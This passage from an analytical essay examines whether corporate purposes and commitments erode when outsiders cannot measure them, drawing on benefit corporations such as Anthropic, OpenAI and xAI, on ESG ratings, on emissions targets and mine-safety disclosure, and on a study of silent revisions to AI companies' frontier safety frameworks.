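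Outsiders may struggle even to find out which companies are benefit corporations. Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) verified public records in 13 jurisdictions and counted close to 7,000 benefit corporations. Of the 3,057 in Colorado, only about 1,000 were in good standing. Delaware, probably one of the states with the most benefit corporations, publishes no comprehensive list.

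Investors have been less wary of benefit corporations than critics expected. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, noted that some critics called the form unworkable and others called it a disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. Their study of venture capital found that investors increasingly believed benefit corporations could earn an adequate return, though the legal status may have been only a secondary factor in their decisions. Dorff and colleagues expected this investment to stay in smaller, newly formed firms for the medium term. That forecast has not held in AI, where Anthropic, a benefit corporation, raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may accept benefit corporations because the stated purpose costs them little, so their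 acceptance is weak evidence that the purpose affects what a company does.

Companies can write a stronger commitment into their charter than the law requires. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compared the charters of all 19 benefit corporations that were or had been listed, excluding shell companies, with those of ordinary companies of similar size, 359 charters in all. Some of the 19 had added several provisions to reinforce their purpose, some had added none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to add them. The study takes this as a sign that some charters are weak because the lawyers were inexperienced, and advises regulators to hold back while practice develops. It did not measure how the companies behaved.

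### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in 2015. B Lab required certified companies to become benefit corporations if their state offered that legal form, and Etsy's deadline was approaching in 2017. That May, under pressure from activist investors, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut jobs. In November, Etsy announced that it would let its certification lapse rather than convert.

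Etsy's decision can be read as investors forcing a company to abandon its values, or as the company giving up a legal experiment while keeping much of the substance. In favor of the second reading, converting to a benefit corporation then required the votes of two-thirds of the shares, and no listed company had done it before. Etsy also said it would keep working on its social and environmental goals, and it later published targets for them. On either reading, Etsy gave up its B Lab certification when keeping it became risky and expensive. The difficulty of measurement explains little, because the certification then rested on a numerical score and was about as easy to check as a commitment to social good can be.

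The French food company Danone went further than Etsy. In June 2020, its shareholders voted, with more than 99% in favour, to make it a *société à mission*, the French counterpart of a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to bring health through food to as many people as possible. French law requires such a company to have a committee monitor its mission and an independent body verify its progress, so Danone faced more scrutiny than a Delaware company would. Nine months later the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Two investment funds had campaigned against him, complaining that Danone's shares lagged behind those of Nestlé and Unilever.

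Critics of purpose-driven companies took Faber's removal as proof that a mission lasts only while the share price holds up. The board could also have simply replaced an executive whose results had disappointed. The pandemic had hurt sales of bottled water, and Faber had planned up to 2,000 job cuts after the company adopted its mission. After he left, Danone kept the vague mission he had written, but that alone does not show whether it still affected decisions.

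### Protection for willing directors

Defenders of the benefit corporation form can accept most of this evidence. They say the form is meant to protect directors who want to serve the company's stated purpose, and shouldn't be expected to compel directors who don't.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, he says, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Had Twitter been a benefit corporation, they could have weighed the public's interest against the price. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise describes the form as giving its board "legal latitude". *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues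 that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider every cost and benefit of a decision, not just its effect on profit.

The latitude that benefit corporation status gives directors matters most when someone offers to buy the company. It adds less in everyday business, because courts already defer to informed and disinterested decisions by the boards of ordinary corporations. If such a board delayed an AI model to run more safety tests, it could usually defend the delay as good for the company in the long run.

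The protection also lasts only as long as shareholders keep it. In 2020, Delaware lowered the vote needed to enter or leave the form from two-thirds of the shares to a simple majority. This made it easier for the software company Veeva to convert in 2021, but it also makes it easier for companies to convert back. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what the statute is worth to a company when shareholders can leave the form so easily.

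If the law protects directors who are willing to pursue a company's stated purpose, whether the company pursues it depends on who chooses the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up unusual arrangements to determine who chooses them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's charter has always stated a broad purpose. Willison (2026) reports that in the 2021 version this was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions changed it to humanity's long-term benefit. The change did not make progress toward the purpose any easier to measure.

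Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company's success. The trust holds a single share with no economic rights, which "generally" lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. In late October 2026, one seat was empty and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

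The trust has only limited control over its board majority. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, but the founders control that vote because another special share gives them 50.1% of it. The trust nominates the seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders are expected to control the committee. Gadinis concludes that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board, and it has no say in everyday decisions.

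Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and said the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. The trust agreement was still not public on 7 October, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. After reading the company's filing later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

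Anthropic's founders are the strongest protection for its purpose, but they would also be the greatest threat to it if they changed their minds. Their special share limits outside investors to 49.9% of the vote, however many shares those investors buy. The special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

Some of Anthropic's other promises are much easier to measure. It put about 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anyone with the right records could check both, but neither limits how the company develops AI. If the public cannot measure "responsible development", it may judge Anthropic by its donations instead. That would be surrogation on a large scale, though nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

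### OpenAI's new structure and its mission

OpenAI began as a charity and later added a business whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. In October 2025 it turned that business into a benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and removed the cap. The Grunin Center explains that the cap could discourage investors. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the new company's directors and held 26% of the company when the change took effect.

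OpenAI's profit cap was a number in a contract, so outsiders could have checked it far more easily than the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI gave up the cap and kept the mission. This is the reverse of what we would expect if hard-to-measure commitments erode first, but it fits an explanation based on cost, because the cap was an obstacle to raising money and the mission was not.

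Because OpenAI had been a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, but they agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. The company must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware ordinarily requires. But the Grunin Center found that the conditions name no metrics, no method for choosing them and no outside benchmark. Officials can easily tell whether they have received the 21 days' notice that the Foundation must give before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own power to appoint directors.

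Under the conditions in the Delaware attorney general's statement, OpenAI Group's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. These conditions remove latitude that a benefit corporation's board normally has, without relying on a measurement. They resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of forbidding the competing activity and share its weakness, because outsiders can rarely see a board's reasons. The conditions may also not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation.

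At about the same time, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from one version of its mission. In its tax filing for 2023, it described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the next filing, it said only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics saw the change as deleting a commitment just as the company took on investors who expected a return.

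However, OpenAI had already used almost the same shorter wording in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles that set out commitments on long-term safety separately. The restructured company must still follow those principles, and the tax filing may simply have been updated to match the charter. Removing the word looks bad, but it changed less than removing the cap did, and the Delaware conditions put more force behind safety than the word in the tax filing did.

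### xAI gives up the form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a published report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC, reported that state records show xAI ended its benefit corporation status in May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

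xAI gave up a vague purpose and a checkable reporting duty in a single step, so we can't tell from this case which one it wanted to drop. Reporting cost little, so cost is a poor explanation unless xAI expected benefit corporation status to get in the way later, perhaps in a merger. The change was in public records but went largely unnoticed for more than a year. As with Murray's missing reports, hardly anyone looked, although checking was easy.

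### Two companies and one kind of contract

A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how much room companies have to interpret these purposes. The Grunin Center compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to similar military contracts that gave the government wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed and said its contract had stronger guardrails than any earlier agreement of the kind. It argued that a good future requires AI companies to work closely with government, and the Grunin Center thinks this argument fits OpenAI's charter well enough.

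Two companies with nearly the same purpose made opposite decisions, and each could cite its purpose to defend its decision. The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit corporation form was not a constraint in this case. OpenAI faced more pressure from its users. Removals of the ChatGPT app from iPhones rose 295% in the days after the deal became public.

A purpose without a measure therefore seems to rule out very little by itself. It can protect directors who would have acted on it anyway, and Anthropic's expensive refusal is at least consistent with that. But Anthropic was a private company when it refused, so it had no public shareholders, and an ordinary company with equally determined founders might have done the same. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit is costly. Anthropic's new shareholders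 can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they can sell their shares, and if they do, the founders and employees will see the price fall the same day.

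## ESG ratings, climate targets and compulsory reporting

A share price gives distant investors a single figure for a company's prospects. Since the 1980s, rating agencies have tried to produce a similar figure for how a company treats the environment, its workers and the public, and for how well it is run. Investors call these environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account. ESG ratings are probably the largest attempt to turn hard-to-measure goals into numbers. If such goals erode because outsiders can't measure them, the ratings should have made them safer.

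### How far the raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ESG scores that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99. If ESG scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that about a third of the companies in one agency's top half are in another's bottom half.

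To find out why, Berg and colleagues took all 709 indicators that the agencies used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They then estimated how much each category counted toward each agency's overall score. This let them divide the disagreement by its source:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both agencies rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by court cases | 56% |
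| Scope | One agency rates lobbying and the other ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both rate lobbying and labour practices, but one gives lobbying more importance | 6% |

Agreeing on which goals matter most would therefore do very little to reduce the disagreement between agencies. Most of it would remain even if they all rated the same topics.

ESG ratings are close to a direct test of how much informed outsiders can disagree about a company's conduct. The rating agencies disagreed even about plain facts. Their scores correlated at 0.92 on whether a company belonged to the UN Global Compact, a public pledge on responsible business, but at only 0.59 on whether the same person served as both chairman and chief executive. Two of the agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions about lobbying.

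Finding out who chairs a board doesn't require fine judgement, so some of this disagreement probably comes from old records or different coding rules. Some of it comes from the agencies' general impressions of companies. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in others, and this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The split between measurement and scope depends on how the researchers sorted the indicators, although a different set of categories gave consistent results.

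Berg and colleagues argue that when ESG ratings disagree, companies have less reason to improve because they can't tell which improvements the market will reward. An executive whose pay depended on one agency's rating might raise that score and neglect everything the agency left out.

### The Business Roundtable statement

A company can also earn a good rating without behaving well. In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement had 181 original signatories and no targets or deadlines.

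Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, studied the 141 of these companies that were publicly traded in the United States and had the necessary data. They used records of federal penalties over $5,000 to compare the signatories with a group of other companies, weighted to match them on size and industry. The signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and had paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. The signatories did not improve relative to their peers after signing.

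Two rating agencies nonetheless scored the signatories above the comparison group. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that ESG scores rise with how much a company discloses about ESG and are unrelated to its legal violations or emissions. The agencies were apparently rewarding the volume of reporting, which is the easiest part of ESG to count.

The penalty records have weaknesses too. A company that inspectors visit often will have more recorded violations than an equally careless one they leave alone. The main comparison used data from 2018 and 2020, so signatories had little time to change, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other public companies to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the statement may have reflected some real commitment.

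It is hard to call this erosion, because the statement never required a company to do anything specific. It did very well by number of signatories, which had grown to 240 by November 2022.

### ESG goals in executive pay

Many investors wanted companies to back such statements by tying part of executives' pay to ESG goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, read the pay disclosures of 97 of the largest American companies. Slightly more than half used ESG goals in setting the chief executive's pay for 2020. Only about a quarter of those disclosed how much the goals counted, and most of these put it between 1.5% and 3% of total pay. On the median package of $21 million, that would be $315,000 to $630,000.

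To judge whether the executive earned this money, an outsider needs a clear target, the result, and enough background to tell how difficult the target was. In Bebchuk and Tallarita's company-by-company list, 18 companies had at least some clear targets and nine disclosed results. Only one, the electricity company Exelon, provided enough background. Exelon's goals concerned how often and for how long its customers lost power, which an electricity company would track anyway. Dow, a chemicals company, aimed for a workforce that was 28.4% women and reported reaching 28.1%, but it didn't give the figure at the start of the year, so the target could have been demanding or almost met already.

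Diversity goals were usually vaguer than Dow's. Of the 31 companies that mentioned diversity as a factor in pay, 26 set no specific goal. These companies made diversity look measurable by including it in a pay formula, but they didn't make it any easier to check.

Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that ESG pay mostly serves executives, who can collect a bonus that nobody can question. Their second objection is the multitask problem, which arises because a company can measure injuries and wages but can't easily measure fair treatment or good relations with a supervisor. Executives could also hit a target without doing any good. For example, a company could meet an emissions goal by selling its dirtiest plants to a buyer that keeps supplying the company, or raise average pay by outsourcing its worst-paid jobs.

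These are arguments about what could happen, since the study did not measure how employees or the environment fared. The two objections are also in tension, because if ESG goals are too small and vague to influence an executive, they are unlikely to distract the executive from anything else.

Some evidence supports tying executive pay to goals that are easier to measure. *Feet to the Fire*, from the Stanford Closer Look Series, cites a 2023 study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein in which companies that tied pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, with no effect on operating performance or share price. The pay may not have caused the reductions, because companies that already planned to cut emissions would have had good reason to offer executives a bonus for it.

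### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Emissions targets are a much better test than the Business Roundtable's statement, because they have a number and a deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They had reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from businesses in a yearly survey. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

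The researchers counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, and as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short. They counted it as vanished if the company stopped mentioning it before then without having met it. They left out companies that had stopped answering the CDP survey, so every company in the vanished group was still reporting other climate data.

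| Outcome | Companies | Share | Announced the outcome in a press release | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Vanished | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A company that drops a climate target and sets a harder one may have learned that it can do more, or it may be giving itself more time. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention this target but included two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

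Jiang and colleagues found signs of both. As a group, companies whose targets vanished had cut their emissions about as much as companies that met their targets. However, some of the vanished targets were for total emissions, which the researchers could check against the companies' later figures. Of these companies, 63% would have missed their targets, compared with 12% of companies that reported an outcome. If the 63% held for all 320 companies with vanished targets, the true number of misses would be about 290 instead of 88. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

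Even this may understate the problem, because a company with several targets was counted as having met its target if it reached one and quietly dropped another.

The missed targets drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss. The media covered three misses, by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted missing their targets. Overall, missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price. Investors had reacted much more harshly when eBay missed an earnings forecast by a cent. Missing a target also had no significant effect on the tone of a company's media coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders, although announcing the target had improved both its ratings and the tone of its coverage.

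The companies that did receive coverage may have suffered for it. In the days around the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused any of this. If it did, a company that expects to miss a target is better off no longer mentioning it than admitting the failure.

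This result fits poorly with the claim that commitments erode because they are hard to measure. The targets were precise and the companies supplied the figures themselves, yet 39% of the companies missed or dropped them. Outsiders could have checked whether the targets were met, but few had a reason to. The earlier illustration of broken promises assumed a 90% chance that outsiders would notice a breach of an easily checked promise, whereas the chance of media coverage for a missed emissions target was about 3%.

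Cost explains the pattern somewhat better. Targets vanished more often in high-emission industries, where cuts are usually harder and more expensive. In the energy industry, targets vanished at about 39% of companies, and only two companies reported missing theirs. But companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them, which we would not expect if cost were the only cause.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

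In April 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. According to State of the Planet, the news site of Columbia University's Climate School, inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months. The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had published such citations on its website since 2000, but few people looked at them. As late as 2015, the site ranked 54,506th among American websites.

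Congress responded with a short provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to include serious citations in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner usually had to tell investors within four business days.

The provision created a natural experiment because it changed who would see the citations without changing the inspections. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries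 fell by 13%. The published 2017 version also reports declines in both.

The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous decade. They had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine and also followed fatal accidents, so the covered mines were not simply more sensitive to disasters or new rules. The number of minor citations did not rise, as would be expected if inspectors had gone easier on the covered mines by recording serious violations as minor ones.

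The fall in injuries is the most important result. The rule was almost entirely about citations, so an owner who cared only about the published record could have fixed what inspectors look for without reducing injuries. But mine operators report injuries themselves, and some may have reported fewer once their safety records were under scrutiny.

In coal mines, where the researchers could measure output, workers produced less per hour as safety improved, and the extra labour cost about 0.9% of revenue. The companies paid for this improvement even though the citations were already public.

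Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company reported an imminent danger, its shares fell 0.4% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings that quarter. Funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible sold the most. Christensen and colleagues found that investors reacted more strongly to citations in a company filing than to those published only on the regulator's website.

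Here, legibility helped safety. The old database listed citations by mine, which made it hard for outsiders to assemble a company's record. The financial reports totalled them by company, so someone far away who knew nothing about mines could compare two mining companies. BP's managers had compared refineries from a distance in the same way, with terrible results, but their injury rate mostly reflected slips and falls, whereas a mining citation refers directly to a hazard that could kill someone.

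### Carbon emissions and conflict minerals

A similar experiment for climate goals began in 2013, when Britain required listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with others in Europe, using emissions figures that the EU's carbon market already collected from both groups. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Once again, the emissions were already being measured before the rule, which made the figures more visible to investors.

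Another provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, aimed at a much more distant harm, required companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mines. *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures* (2021) found that conflict in the affected mining regions fell by roughly 15% on average, with no sign that the conflict had moved elsewhere. This evidence is less settled, because a 2018 study by Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt found that the law had increased violence in eastern Congo in its early years.

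Jiang and colleagues also found that emissions targets disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure, which seems to conflict with the British result. They suggest that companies in these countries are under more pressure to meet their targets, so missing one publicly would do them more harm and quietly dropping it is more attractive. The two findings are compatible if the law requires a company to publish its emissions but lets it stop mentioning its target. The company may well then emit less, but readers would have to find the old target to know that the company had missed it.

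### Reporting rules and targets since 2024

Regulators tried to close this gap, then partly withdrew. In March 2024, the SEC adopted a rule that would have required companies to disclose significant climate targets and their progress toward them. It suspended the rule within a month, after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

The European Union's 2022 sustainability reporting law would eventually have applied to about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of them, arguing that the rules were a burden and made European business less competitive. The final version of the change became law in early 2026 and limits the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. The largest polluters probably still have to report, so the lost information is mainly about medium-sized companies.

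The EU's stated reason was cost, but the Commission also said it would favour figures over narrative text when shortening the list of items companies must report. This is a clear case of legibility pressure, because a harm that a company can describe but not count is more likely to drop out of its report, however important it is.

Climate targets remain common among large American companies. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% in the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies. It also describes many of the targets as at risk. Given what happened to the targets for 2020, the number of companies with a target is weak evidence of how many will meet it or even report the outcome.

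In March 2024 Shell publicly dropped a target to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 45% by 2035, citing uncertainty about how fast the world would move away from fossil fuels. It kept its goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. The target it dropped would have constrained it sooner than the one it kept, and outsiders could have checked it more easily. OpenAI later gave up the same kind of commitment when it dropped its profit cap.

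### When a number protects a goal

The mining citations and the 2020 emissions targets were both numbers, but they differed in who controlled their publication. Inspectors issued the citations, and the law required companies to include them in their financial reports however bad they looked. Companies chose their own emissions targets, reported their own progress and could stop whenever they liked, which makes such numbers a weak protection when the results are embarrassing.

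Compulsory publication was not enough either, since Upper Big Branch's citations were public before the explosion. Such citations began to influence mine owners when they reached investors who could sell the shares. It also mattered that the citations were closely related to the harm people cared about. An ESG score that mostly measures how much a company has written about workers or rivers may do little for them, even if it reaches every investor.

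Laws that make AI companies publish safety information will face the same difficulties, without mining's advantage that two inspectors can usually agree on whether a roof support is missing. Where informed outsiders disagree as widely as ESG raters do, forcing companies to publish a score would mostly make the disagreement public.

The mining results also don't rule out harm to goals that nobody counted. Christensen and colleagues measured citations, injuries and output, but not lung disease from coal dust, which can take decades to appear and would not show up in a year's injury figures. If mine owners paid for accident prevention by spending less on dust control, the study would have shown the drop in injuries but not the harm from the dust.

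## Comparing successive versions of AI safety frameworks

AI companies control their safety frameworks much as other companies controlled their emissions targets for 2020. The AI companies choose the wording, judge their own compliance and can rewrite the document whenever they like. But old versions usually remain available on company websites or in the Internet Archive, so outsiders can compare them line by line and see which commitments a company loosened.

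*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks, which both companies revised while the researchers were scoring them. The researchers found several looser commitments, but warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a retreat from a sensible correction when a company does not explain its changes. Zhu extended the comparison to every company that had published at least two versions, and checked whether each had told readers what it changed.

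### Coding 710 commitments

Seven of the twelve companies with a framework had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these companies, matching each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and looking for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, though a commitment that lasted through three versions could appear twice, once for each comparison.

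A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). Between two versions, the company could keep it, strengthen it, weaken it, remove it, move it to a companion document or add it. A change is material if it alters any of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly it binds the company
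- what the company discloses
- what follows from a test result

A change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as a weakening.

Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, usually a changelog or a blog post, and classified each material change as announced, partially announced or silent. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog lists this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is a partial announcement because readers learn that the schedule changed but not that the discussions may become less frequent.

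The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate is (27 + 31)/86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 0.31.

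### What the companies left out of their accounts

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 64% of these changes were silent, and on the lenient reading, 30% were. For roughly a third of the changes, the company mentioned the general subject but did not say how it had changed.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
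|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
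| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The rates depend on how finely one divides a framework into commitments, because a company that describes its changes by theme will leave out more of them if each theme contains many small promises. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

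Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but still did not mention that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also did not mention that the company's commitments on security audits had moved to a separate compliance document. Anthropic also publishes a changelog for that document, but the document's three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that had hosted them, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

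Companies that itemised more of their changes tended to have lower rates, although eight revisions are too few to measure this well. Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy of the old text, solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu found five material changes in one of these smaller revisions. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries missed or only partly identified two of them. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter, because it marks punctuation fixes and deleted commitments in the same way.

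### Looser commitments and new ones

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. This figure stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed, and if all of them had counted as strengthenings, the figure would still be about 58%.

The 75% is a share of the changes only. Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, the companies loosened, removed or moved about 43%, strengthened 14%, and left the remaining 43% materially unchanged.

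The figure also includes removals but not additions, which makes the frameworks appear to have shrunk when they grew. Companies added 173 commitments and strengthened 77, slightly more in total than the 230 they weakened, removed or moved. In the eight revisions with an account, companies removed 31 commitments and added 151. A more even comparison uses only commitments that stayed in the framework with different wording. Companies weakened 148 of these and strengthened 54, so 73% of these changes were still weakenings.

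This leaves more room for learning as an explanation than the 75% alone suggests. A company that discovers new dangers would add commitments, and some of the additions are consistent with that. In version 3.0, for example, Google added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google described research on this danger as "nascent", so it was taking on a commitment that would be hard to measure. But new commitments can be weak, because even a statement that the company "may" do something counts as one. A third of the additions also came from a single revision by Meta.

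Meta's revision was one of the exceptions to the general weakening, strengthening 13 commitments and weakening 11. Another was xAI's revision of December 2025, although it changed only four existing commitments. The clearest exception was Google's version 3.1, published in April 2026, which strengthened ten and weakened six. It introduced a lower tier of thresholds for dangers that are significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended level of security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to cover insider threats and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes these as the update's two main changes.

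Google's changelog for version 3.1 of its safety framework does not list every change. Version 3.0 promised a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model outside the company. In version 3.1, Google added a footnote that lets it skip the corresponding assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The six-item changelog refers to this only as "more detail on our risk management process". Google's security levels are recommendations, and it can accept a lower level if rivals apply that level to similar models.

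### How companies describe weakenings

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. This table, calculated from Zhu's counts, shows the reason more clearly by separating the three classes of announcement.

| Change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
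| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Companies left out changes that weakened commitments about as often as changes that strengthened them, as structural secrecy would predict if the people writing a changelog simply miss things. When companies did mention a change, they were usually clear about having strengthened a commitment but often vague about having weakened one. This difference could be deliberate, or it could come from the common habit of describing one's own work as an improvement.

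The pattern held within seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, at least seven of eight would lean the same way about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Several of the comparisons also rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's, which strengthened only two commitments.

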